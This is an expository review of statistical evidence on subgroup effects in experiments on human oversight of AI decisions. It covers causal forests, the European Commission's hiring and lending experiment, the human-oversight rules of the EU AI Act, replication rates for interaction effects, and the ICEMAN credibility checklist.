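The predicted outcome is for someone with the same characteristics and the same treatment. Suppose half the reviewers were warned and the forest predicts an effect of 15 points for one warned reviewer. If this reviewer corrected 70% of errors instead of the predicted 60%, the score is 15 + 2 × 10 = 35. A single score is very noisy, but in an experiment the scores are right on average even when the forest's predictions are not.

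The projection fits straight lines, so it can miss a trait whose effect rises and then falls. Horowitz and Kahn found such a pattern for background in AI, with people who had a little knowledge relying on AI most.

Small samples can make these checks unstable. Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, applies a causal forest to 722 people from an experiment on a job programme and tests whether the effect on earnings differs between five groups sorted by predicted effect. When he builds the forest on two-thirds of the sample and tests it on the rest, the p-value is 0.082. With three-part cross-fitting, it is below 0.001. The estimated effect for the group with the lowest predicted effect also changes, from a gain of about $3,400 a year with the first method to a loss of about $3,700 with the second. Such swings are unsurprising, because holding out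 one-third of the sample leaves only about 48 people in each group.

### The As-If Machine: eight forests and one lasting result

Oversight experiments often have a few hundred to a thousand participants. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used causal forests on samples of that size, but to study persuasion. Participants wrote a story about their own lives with an AI system that supplied a personalized opening and suggested how to continue. One experiment was about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other about a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). The researchers compared writing these stories with reading an expert's story on the same topic, and with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

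The researchers measured how close the risk felt and which policies people supported. With two outcomes, two comparisons and two experiments, they needed eight forests, each with 564 to 644 people. They had planned the forests in advance but labelled them exploratory. For each forest, they projected the effects onto 13 or 17 traits and reported q-values, which are p-values adjusted to limit the expected share of false discoveries.

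The table lists every trait that reached p < 0.05 in the science experiment, along with its result in the satellite experiment. Each coefficient is how much the effect changes, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the trait rises by one standard deviation.

| Trait, outcome and comparison | Science funding | p | q | Satellites | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic, closeness, unrelated writing | −0.36 | <0.001 | ≤0.001 | −0.27 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
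| Age, closeness, unrelated writing | −0.21 | 0.010 | 0.084 | −0.21 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| Tendency to personal distress, closeness, unrelated writing | −0.18 | 0.018 | 0.099 | 0.07 | 0.396 | 1.000 |
| Age, attitudes, unrelated writing | −0.18 | 0.039 | 0.913 | −0.14 | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| Income, closeness, expert's story | −0.15 | 0.030 | 0.451 | −0.05 | 0.370 | 0.881 |
| Vividness of mental imagery, attitudes, expert's story | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.674 | −0.12 | 0.122 | 1.000 |

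The eight forests have 120 trait coefficients in total. If no trait mattered, about six would have p-values below 0.05, and nine did. Only familiarity remained significant after the adjustment, in both experiments. Ashkinaze and colleagues had already preregistered the hypothesis that the system would work better on people who knew less about the topic, so the forests confirmed one expected difference but found no new one that remained significant.

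The second experiment also directly tests the subgroup results from the first. If all six results in the table had been hypotheses for the satellite experiment, a Holm correction would have given familiarity a p-value of 0.007 and age a p-value of 0.074 for closeness. Age would be worth registering as a hypothesis in a third experiment. The results for distress and imagery changed sign, as one would expect if the original results were due to chance.

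The forests could have missed substantial differences. When the outcome is closeness and the comparison is with unrelated writing, the coefficients have standard errors of about 0.085. A trait's coefficient would have to be about 0.24 to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, before any correction for multiple tests. Ashkinaze and colleagues also conclude that people's attitudes to AI did not change how well the system worked. All eight coefficients were small and nonsignificant, but some intervals extend to −0.3.

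The comparison with unrelated writing is weaker because those forests included the length of each person's story, the number of AI suggestions they received, the share they accepted and the share of words the AI wrote. All four come from the task, so the topic may have affected them, just as the advice may have affected the Dutch civil servants' later answers about familiarity. Adjusting for these four variables can distort the coefficients for other traits. In the science experiment, a simple preregistered comparison gave a closeness effect of 1.09 standard deviations among less familiar people and 0.52 among the others, so the familiarity result does not depend on the forests' choice of variables.

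When the control group read the expert's story, the same simple comparison and the forest gave different results. The effect was 0.55 among less familiar people and 0.16 among the rest, but the forest's coefficient for familiarity was −0.09 and not significant (p = 0.195). The projection holds the other traits constant, fits a straight line and leaves out people with incomplete data, and any of these could explain the difference. Someone who reported only the forest would conclude that familiarity mattered little in this comparison.

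### The student reminders: did the forest choose better than simple rules?

Causal forests have more data in the student-aid experiment, which included over 53,000 students at the City University of New York in 2017 and 2018. A randomly chosen group received texts and emails reminding them to renew their aid applications by a deadline. The reminders raised the share who applied on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018. Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should remind if it could not remind everyone.

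The forest predicted effects from about 0 to 15 points for the 2017 students. The calibration slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.79 across both years and different sets of student data, and all were significantly above zero. The effects therefore varied, but by less than the forest predicted. The forest also ranked students imperfectly. When it used information available before the semester in 2017, the effect was 1.8 points larger in the second-lowest quarter of predictions than in the lowest, compared with 6.3 points larger in the third quarter and 4.9 in the top quarter. The RATE test was significant in 2017, but its p-value was 0.08 for the equivalent 2018 data.

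Much of the variation arose because some students had dropped out by the time the reminders went out, and they responded less. Athey and colleagues found that splitting students by enrolment separated large effects from small ones about as well as using the forest's predictions to split them into two groups of the same sizes. *Behavioral case study #1*, drawing on an earlier analysis, reports that nearly 80% of students in the lowest quarter of predicted effects were not enrolled, compared with under 1% in the highest quarter.

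Athey and colleagues compared several ways of choosing half of the 2017 students, using only what the university knew before the semester:

| Students reminded | Share of the full benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 50% | by definition |
| Largest effects predicted by the forest | 68% | 60% to 77% |
| Largest effects predicted by a simple model | about 75% | 67% to 84% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | under a third | not given here |

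The simple model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If the odds rise by half, a student with a 5% chance goes to about 7%, one with a 50% chance goes to 60%, and one with a 95% chance goes to about 97%. The rule therefore favours students with middling chances of applying. The simple model estimates only one number for the treatment effect, while the forest estimates a different effect for every kind of student. The intervals for the simple model and the forest overlap a good deal, so the simple model's advantage is less certain than the failure of the bottom rule.

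That rule sends reminders to the students least likely to apply, who seem to need them most. Most of these students were too far from applying for a text message to make a difference. A manager who gives a new warning to the weakest reviewers first is likewise assuming that the people who seem to need help most will benefit most from it, and only an experiment can show whether that is true of oversight. The student data also show why causal estimates are better than guesses, since the university could not have known beforehand which simple rule would work.

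Even this experiment was not designed to study variation in effects, and Athey and colleagues describe their estimates as noisy. In simulations with half as many students, the forest did worse relative to the simple model unless the effects varied a great deal. The first calibration slope for 2017 was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.23 from about 25,000 students. With 1,340 participants, about as many as in the Greek teacher experiment, the standard error would be close to 1 even if the predictions were equally good, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 0.76 from zero.

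### Oversight experiments

A limited search found no experiment on human oversight that used a causal forest. Some oversight experiments do report the kind of variation that a forest could examine. In *Better Together?* (2025), a trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills randomized whether child-protection workers could consult an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reported families to investigate. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% and lowered a broader index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations.

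Grimon and Mills report that the gains were concentrated in more complex referrals, including those where workers expressed uncertainty. A forest could search everything recorded before the workers met for other such patterns, without anyone having to define "complex". It could not safely use the workers' notes from the meeting, because seeing the score may have changed what they wrote. The score also improved equity more in larger teams, but managers did not assign workers to teams at random, so the difference may have come from who was on the larger teams rather than from their size.

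The sample is large for an oversight experiment but small for a subgroup search. If the score was available in half the cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.029 standard deviations for the average effect on the harm index, and 0.058 for an interaction between two equal groups. Even if all of the benefit went to the more complex half of referrals, the interaction would be 0.10 standard deviations, and the power to detect it would be about 40%. Good control variables would reduce the standard errors and raise the power somewhat.

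The method may be more useful when applied to cases than to people, since features of the case predicted the radiologists' gains better than their own traits did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) takes a related approach, deriving rules for when to show a decision-maker an AI recommendation and when the decision-maker should follow it. An agency could use such rules to withhold AI advice in cases where the advice tends to mislead people.

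### What a forest leaves to the researcher

In the Greek teacher experiment, a forest could search combinations of traits, such as being young, highly educated and confident with technology, and choose its own cut-offs. This would leave researchers with fewer analysis choices that the data could influence. But if these three traits were independent and each split the teachers evenly, only about 85 of the 677 teachers who saw harsh marks would have all three. The standard error of the label's effect in that group would be about 0.28 points, almost as large as the average effect of 0.30.

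Researchers still have to choose the forest's inputs. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used AI agents to collect text about local conditions before each experiment in 11 datasets, then converted the text to numbers that causal forests could use. Changing only the model that did the conversion significantly changed the ranking of people by predicted effect. In 188 tests comparing two ways of collecting the text, only seven differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

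Researchers also choose how to tune the forest. Athey and colleagues set the minimum leaf size to give accurate estimates in one analysis and to perform well at targeting in another. They found similar results with other settings, but readers can judge how much the results depend on tuning only when researchers report such checks.

Many researchers leave out basic details of how they ran their causal forests. Rehill reviewed 133 peer-reviewed papers that applied the method, 54 of them based on experiments. Of the 133, 54 did not name the software used and 69 did not give the number of trees. Only seven of the experimental papers explained whether the researchers had used the known chance of treatment or estimated it. All seven had estimated it, although Rehill thinks the known value is probably better.

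Many of the papers also used weak methods to present their results. Rehill counted 33 papers with a histogram of predicted effects but only nine with a RATE or something similar. Another 35 reported variable importance, a count of how often the trees split people by each variable, weighted toward splits near the top. This measure doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the effect, and it usually has no margin of error. When two variables are closely related, such as age and experience, they share the count, so both can look unimportant. Seven papers regressed the forest's predictions, rather than the corrected scores, on traits, which can bias the coefficients and make the standard errors too small.

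Rehill is most concerned about small samples. Researchers may use the forest to see which variables seem important, choose subgroups on that basis, and then test those subgroups in the same data, which creates a new set of forking paths. Rehill suggests first testing whether the effect varies at all, with a calibration test or a RATE on held-out data, and looking at particular traits only if it does. The review covers only academic papers published up to early 2024, so practice may have improved since, and some researchers may have run checks they did not report.

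Even a forest that passes every check describes only differences between existing groups. If it shows that a warning works best for reviewers who have handled at least 200 files, a manager can use that to decide who sees it. But as with the Dutch civil servants' familiarity with algorithms, this is not evidence of causal moderation, so giving newcomers 200 files might not make the warning work better for them.

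## The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment: from a mixed result to policy advice

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an oversight experiment with recruiters and bankers. According to the Commission's project page, the researchers wanted to know whether unbiased AI advice makes people's decisions less discriminatory and whether biased advice makes them more discriminatory. They concluded that an AI programmed to be fair reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and they used the results to advise on applying the EU's AI Act.

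### The experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with three stages. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points that grew to 300. The researchers then trained AI models to predict, from personal characteristics, who would do well at the sums (for the hiring version) or repay a lot (for the lending version). Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals were shown 12 pairs of first-stage participants as applicants and chose one from each pair. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

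The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AI used neither characteristic. The researchers explain in their full report for the Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), that they first tried to protect both characteristics by reweighting the training data but could not make this work for both at once. They removed the two characteristics instead. A model built this way can still disadvantage women indirectly, for example through income, which was a highly important input to the fair lending AI.

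Participants knew which kind of AI they had. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told everyone with an AI that they could ignore its advice. The experiment tests whether people resist a bias they know about, which should be easier than spotting a hidden one. But participants were paid more for picking productive applicants, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two (about 92% against 85% in lending), so they had a financial reason to follow it.

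The professionals who finished may also have understood the task better than most of their colleagues would. Of the 2,852 who started, the researchers screened out 985 for failing questions about the experiment.

### How much the advice mattered

Participants chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI rated that applicant two grades higher than the other. Choosing at random would give 50%. Some of the five-point difference would probably have appeared without any AI, because people and the AI both tended to prefer applicants with, for instance, better interviews. But a higher grade still raised an applicant's chances of being chosen after the researchers controlled for these characteristics, so the advice itself had some influence.

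| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Having an AI's advice did not help people choose more productive applicants, although always following it would have. The size of that gain is uncertain because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants and kept no separate test set.

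Gaudeul and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that people would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, and the data did not support this. Their stronger conclusion, that people were "equally likely" to follow either, would need an equivalence test like the one in the study of job seekers, and they do not report one.

A rough calculation shows what the data can rule out. Each AI group made about 5,700 choices. If half of the pairs came with a recommendation for one applicant, and if choices were independent, the difference between the groups in how often they followed advice has this standard error:

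√(2 × 0.25/2,850) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

A 95% interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of the estimate, so a large difference between the two AIs is unlikely. But the advice moved choices by only about five points. One AI could have moved them by six points and the other by four, and the experiment might not have detected the difference.

In a survey after the task, users of the fair AI and users of the other system also gave similar fairness ratings, although they had read which system was which. How much people said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it, so an employer would learn little about whether its recruiters defer to a system by asking them.

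### Gender bias and nationality bias

The gender bias that the fair AI reduced was a bias against men. The report's regression for the group without AI implies that participants chose a woman over an otherwise identical man 54.2% of the time and an Italian over an otherwise identical German 47.2% of the time. Only the first figure differs significantly from 50%, although the second also does once the researchers add participants' stated preferences to the regression.

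Participants showed a strong home bias that does not appear in the average for nationality. The same regression implies that German participants chose the Italian 43.7% of the time and Italian participants 50.7%. The researchers tested this difference directly and found it highly significant (p < 0.001).

With the fair AI, the preference for women was no longer statistically significant, while German participants continued to favour Germans. The researchers published the estimates for the two AI groups only as charts. For the paper, they ran a separate regression for each group, so their claim that the fair AI reduced gender bias is based on the estimate being significant without AI and nonsignificant with the fair AI.

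That comparison does not establish a reduction. The estimate of 4.2 points without AI has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, which puts it between 1.96 and 2.58 standard errors from zero. If the estimate with the fair AI were exactly zero and equally precise, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error √2 times as large. That difference would be 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value between about 0.07 and 0.17. The fair AI may well have reduced the bias, but the evidence is weaker than the summaries suggest.

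The contrast between gender and nationality is weaker still. If the fair AI removed all of the gender bias and left the nationality bias unchanged, the two changes differ by 4.2 points. By the same reasoning, and treating the two estimates as independent, the standard error of that difference is at least 3.1 points, which gives a p-value of at least 0.17. Gaudeul and colleagues do not report a test of the difference. The average nationality bias was also smaller initially, so the fair AI had less to remove.

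For the later report, the researchers combined all three groups in one regression with interaction terms. This is the right model for testing whether an AI changed a bias, but they don't report the size or p-value of those changes.

The two accounts also differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. According to the paper, it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. In the report's main results, gender bias shrank with either AI, and the generic AI produced a bias against women only among male participants. Yet the report's executive summary states without qualification that the generic AI introduced a bias against women. Both accounts find that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

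The codebook for the public data codes women as 1 and men as 2, which would reverse the sign of the report's formula for gender, so anyone reanalysing the data should check the coding. The direction given in the report's text is probably right, since otherwise an AI that favoured men would have pushed people towards women.

### Country, profession and participants' own preferences

The researchers recruited about 350 people in each combination of country and profession. Like recruiting debate judges by belief, this suggests they meant to compare the groups, but it does not commit them to a particular test.

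The researchers probably planned to test participants' own preferences as a moderator, because they measured them before the task and connect them in the report to "hypotheses 9 and 10". They present the splits by participants' gender and country as a follow-up to patterns in earlier results, so a reader would need the registration to tell whether those splits were planned. On profession, they found that bankers without AI showed no significant bias by gender or nationality, but they do not report whether either AI affected bankers and recruiters differently.

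The report contains contradictory claims about which country's participants the AI influenced more. In one passage, the researchers write that the generic AI increased bias against Italians more among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without AI. In the next section, they write that it influenced Germans more than Italians. The experiment is also too small to support such claims. For gender bias, the change caused by an AI has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, so the difference in that change between two halves of the sample has a standard error of at least 4.6 points. The change would have to differ by about 13 points between the halves for an 80% chance of detection, which is three times the gender bias without AI.

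The question about preferences came from a theory that even a fair AI could make discrimination more precise, because accurate advice removes errors that sometimes help the candidate facing discrimination. Suppose a woman would complete 7 units of work and a man 6, and a biased recruiter hires the man unless the woman seems at least 2 units better. If an AI predicts both figures exactly, the recruiter hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter has to guess, and might estimate 8 for the woman and 5 for the man and hire her.

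If the theory held here, participants' stated preferences would predict their choices more strongly when they had an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent difference and took this as reassuring. But they do not say how large a difference could have gone undetected, so the result does not rule the theory out.

They also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This doesn't establish selective adherence, because it can happen even if the AI has the same influence on everyone. Suppose a participant's preference raises the chance of choosing the woman from 50% to 55%, and a recommendation moves that chance 5 points toward whichever candidate the AI recommends. The participant then follows the AI 60% of the time when it recommends the woman and 50% of the time when it recommends the man.

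### One experiment, three summaries

The Commission's researchers have published several accounts of how people responded to the advice. The first was the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a post for a general audience on the website of the Joint Research Centre's policy unit. A conference abstract followed, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*. The EU Policy Lab's second post, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accompanied the full report.

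| Summary | Response to the advice | Account of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Post, March 2024 | People "largely ignored" it | They ignored it in line with their discriminatory preferences |
| Conference abstract, 2024 | People followed it in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had | They tended to endorse advice that matched their preferences |
| Post, January 2025 | People were "just as likely" to follow either AI | The fair AI reduced gender bias, but human biases still had an influence |

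All three descriptions can fit the same data. People who follow advice 55% of the time when chance would give 50% are largely ignoring it, and they may be ignoring both AIs equally. But a manager who reads the first post might try to make reviewers trust the system more, while someone who reads the last might worry that reviewers accept biased advice as readily as fair advice and try to make them more suspicious.

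The 55% figure is the easiest to misread. The abstract does not mention that participants chose between two applicants, so a reader could take the figure to mean that people accepted a majority of the AI's decisions. In the paper, the figure also applies only to the strongest recommendations.

The January 2025 post does not mention nationality or that the original gender bias favoured women. Most readers will probably assume that the fair AI helped women, but in this experiment it removed an advantage they had.

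In the paper's conclusion, Gaudeul and colleagues also describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The earnings figures support this if algorithm aversion means ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. The term can also mean trusting an algorithm less than a human adviser, which the experiment cannot show because nobody received advice from a human. People also did not ignore the generic AI completely, since it affected their choice between Italians and Germans.

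### From the results to recommendations

In January 2025, the EU Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim has reasonable support, since the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians even though they knew about its bias. But to judge whether oversight helped, we would also need to know how much the AI would have discriminated if it had decided alone. The researchers say in the report's introduction that they compare people with AI, people without it and AI alone, but their discrimination results cover only the first two.

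Oversight may in fact have removed most of the generic AI's bias. Suppose it recommended the man in 70% of the pairs that included a man and a woman. If it had decided alone, women would have won 30% of those pairs. If people followed its advice 55% of the time, women would win:

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 55% = 48%

That is below the 54% without AI, so the overseers let some of the bias through, but it is far above 30%. The 70% is made up, but the real figure could be calculated from the public data. The report needs this comparison to support its claim that the study "overturns" the assumption that human oversight counteracts AI bias. Overseers this indifferent to advice would also lose most of the benefit of a fair system.

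The EU Policy Lab recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI, training, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. The experiment tested none of these, because the researchers randomized only the type of AI. The recommendations come mostly from interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment and from workshops with 14 experts on fair AI and 8 policymakers. Interviewees asked for guidance on overriding and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. These interviews give sensible reasons to try better guidelines and feedback, but it would take a second experiment to show whether they reduce discrimination.

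### What Article 14 requires

The researchers hoped to make Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, more practical. Under the European Commission's text, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override or stop it, understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

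Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the overseers' own prejudices. The German participants preferred Germans even without any AI, so their preference was not automation bias. A warning against over-reliance would not reduce it, and could make things worse if it encouraged people to override a fair system.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, because the generic AI still affected participants' choices even though they knew how it treated gender and nationality. But everyone who used that AI received the warning, so the researchers could not measure how much the warning helped. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working context that cause automation bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance, for example, but the employer decides how long a recruiter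 has for each file and what the recruiter's bonus depends on.

The rules for AI used in employment and credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The regulation also allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, because lawmakers recognised that deployers' actions can also cause discriminatory bias. This could help organisations monitor decisions after human review, as the Joint Research Centre recommends, although the lawmakers do not mention its experiment in explaining the change.

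Official guidance on oversight is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding. They cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. Under the draft, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), involving a person "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the rules for a hiring system by having a recruiter approve its choices.

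Data protection authorities have said more about how oversight can fail. CNIL, the French authority, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that human intervention can make results worse when people accept suggestions blindly or reject them on principle. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists flawed assumptions about oversight in the TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), including the assumption that human oversight can help address a system's shortcomings. The paper takes its definition of oversight from Sterz and colleagues and recommends training, audits, checks on samples of decisions and enough time for review. It does not offer a legal interpretation of the AI Act.

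The Joint Research Centre's experiment has reached at least one national regulator directly. Poland's data protection authority (UODO) passed on the Commission's January 2025 summary in its bulletin, *Zrozumienie wpływu interakcji człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją na dyskryminację*.

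## What a study should show before it shapes deployment rules

The Joint Research Centre based advice on a contrast between gender and nationality bias without reporting a test of that contrast. Most subgroup results from the other experiments also lack something a deployer should want before treating two groups differently. The table compares the main results. A p-value after "≈" is a rough calculation from published figures.

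| Comparison | Kind of moderator | Planned? | Interaction tested? | Smallest group | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers: harsh or lenient mark | Randomized | Not in the public plan | Yes, reported as significant; rough check p ≈ 0.15 | 662 teachers | No |
| Greek teachers: younger or older | Trait | Not in the public plan | Yes, in an appendix; rough check p ≈ 0.1 | About 300 teachers | No |
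| US job seekers: value of an appeal or opt-out, with or without a human in the decision | Randomized | Yes | Yes, p = 0.021 and p = 0.99 | 1,919 people, 16 judgments each | No |
| Chatbot users: chatbot right or wrong | Type of case | No | Only for a different outcome, p = 0.48 | About 190 answers | No |
| Dutch citizens before the benefits scandal or civil servants after it | Time and sample | No | Rough check p ≈ 0.004 | 792 people | No |
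| Dutch civil servants: familiar with public algorithms or not | Trait, asked after the task | No | Yes, p = 0.138 | 498 people | No |
| Radiologists: experience, specialism, past use of AI | Traits | Unclear | Yes, no reliable difference | 136 people in all | Conflicting evidence on experience |
| Bail judges: former police officers or not | Trait | Unclear | Yes, p ≈ 0.04 before correction | 62 people in all | No |
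| Judges of AI debates: beliefs about COVID-19 | Trait | Groups chosen in advance | Yes, p = 0.13 | 34 people | No |
| Recruiters and lenders: gender or nationality bias | Type of bias | Unclear | Not reported | 460 people | No |

None of these comparisons combines a planned direction, a clear interaction and a successful repeat. In most cases, "no" in the last column means that no repeat has been found, not that one failed. The best-planned comparison, among job seekers, produced one null result and one weak one. The Dutch comparison has the smallest p-value but also the most alternative explanations, because its two samples differed in much more than the date.

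### How subgroup claims have fared elsewhere

Medical researchers have checked each other's subgroup claims for decades. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 207 trials with subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, researchers claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. They had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 4 of those 64 trials, and the interaction test was significant in only 6.

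In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski (2017) found 117 subgroup claims in trial abstracts, of which 46 were supported by a significant interaction. They found that other researchers had tried to confirm only 5 of those 46, and no attempt produced a significant interaction.

The five failed repeats are weaker evidence against the claims than they seem. If half of the claims were true and each was repeated once with 40% power, all five repeats would fail about a third of the time. It is more revealing that nobody had tried to confirm the other 41 claims, although doctors could already read them in the abstracts.

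Psychology and economics have more replication studies. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, collected 131 of them from four large projects. They counted a replication as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. By that standard, 8 of 41 interaction effects replicated (20%), compared with 48 of 90 other effects (53%).

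Part of that gap may come from the replications, since a sample large enough to detect an average effect is often too small to detect an interaction. The interactions also came disproportionately from social psychology, where the original effects were smaller. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) reports that 37 of the 41 interactions came from a single project. The 20% figure is therefore a poor forecast for oversight research, but it is a good reason to trust an interaction less at first than an average effect.

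Schweizer and Köppel explain the low rate by how plausible an interaction was before the study and how much power the study had. At 10% power, about 67% of significant interactions are real if half of those tested are real, but only 33% if one in five is. Researchers can increase plausibility by testing interactions that a theory or earlier study predicts, and power by recruiting more people.

A typical psychology experiment needs an estimated 256 participants for 80% power if the moderator reverses the effect, 1,024 if it removes the effect, and 5,575 if it only weakens it. These numbers depend on assumptions about typical effect sizes, but their order is useful. A study needs far more participants to establish that a warning works less well for newcomers than to establish that it backfires for them.

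In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged colleagues to find out which treatments suit which people. By 1975 he was complaining that similar studies kept finding different interactions, as von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) recount in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*. They also report that the median interaction in psychology is only about 0.05 standard deviations, which few oversight experiments could detect.

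### The case for studying variation

Ignoring subgroups is also risky. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, argue that an average effect can be badly misleading when it is measured in unusual places. Their main example is Opower, a company that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In 17 early experiments with about 600,000 households, these comparisons cut energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme reached another 8 million households, the average effect was much smaller.

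Chance is a very unlikely explanation with samples of that size. The first communities to join were richer and cared more about the environment, so they had the motive to save energy and easy ways to do it, such as heating a swimming pool less. A hospital that volunteers to test a new warning system may differ just as much from the hospitals that later have to use it.

Bryan and colleagues recommend designing experiments to measure variation, rather than searching finished experiments for subgroups. Their model is the National Study of Learning Mindsets, which Yeager led. It tested, in a random sample of US public high schools, a short online lesson teaching pupils that intelligence can develop. The researchers included extra schools where they expected weak effects, to have enough statistical power to compare schools. They also registered their analyses, measured whether pupils' peers supported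 the lesson's message, and had independent statisticians carry out a blinded analysis.

The lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving pupils, and it worked better in schools with supportive norms. Bryan and colleagues write in one passage that it had no effect in other schools, and in another that its effect there was weaker. That difference would matter to a school deciding whether to use the lesson. They acknowledge that comparing existing schools cannot show that norms caused the lesson to work better in some than in others.

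Critics worry that researchers who expect effects to vary can explain away almost any failed replication by pointing to a different sample. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* (2023) describes how mindset researchers went from claiming large overall gains to claiming that the lesson works best for certain groups and in certain circumstances. Researchers have much less room to explain away failures if they register in advance which samples should show the effect.

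In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 survey experiments with repeats on other samples. They found that, with some exceptions, the treatments had similar effects on different kinds of people.

The two positions can be reconciled. A survey experiment gives everyone the same brief treatment in the same artificial setting, while Opower's households differed in what they could do with the information. Most oversight experiments resemble the surveys because they change a label or an explanation in a short online task, so large differences between kinds of people would be surprising. Differences may well be larger between workplaces, where reviewers' time, bosses and systems vary. A researcher with money for one more comparison would probably learn more by adding a second workplace than by testing another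 personal trait.

### Five questions about a subgroup claim

Medicine has a checklist called ICEMAN for judging subgroup claims. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) describe how they made it in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. They collected 36 criteria from earlier publications, had a group of 15 researchers reduce them to a short list, and tested drafts on 17 potential users. The first question in their manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, is whether a study's researchers measured the moderator before randomization. If they did not, the checklist usually does not apply, except for fixed traits such as age.

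Five questions follow for a randomized trial, each with four possible answers:

| Question | Definitely lowers credibility | Probably lowers it | Probably raises it | Definitely raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | No, or they predicted the opposite | Vague prediction | Clear statement, but no earlier protocol | Yes, in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | It points the other way | Little, none or unclear | Some, such as a large observational study | Strong, such as a significant interaction in a similar trial |
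| What is the interaction's p-value? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or unavailable | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| Did they test only a few moderators? | More than 10 without correction, or openly exploratory | 4 to 10 without correction, or number unknown | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or a correction |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Cut-off chosen to fit the data | Cut-off of unclear origin | Planned cut-off | No cut-off, full range used |

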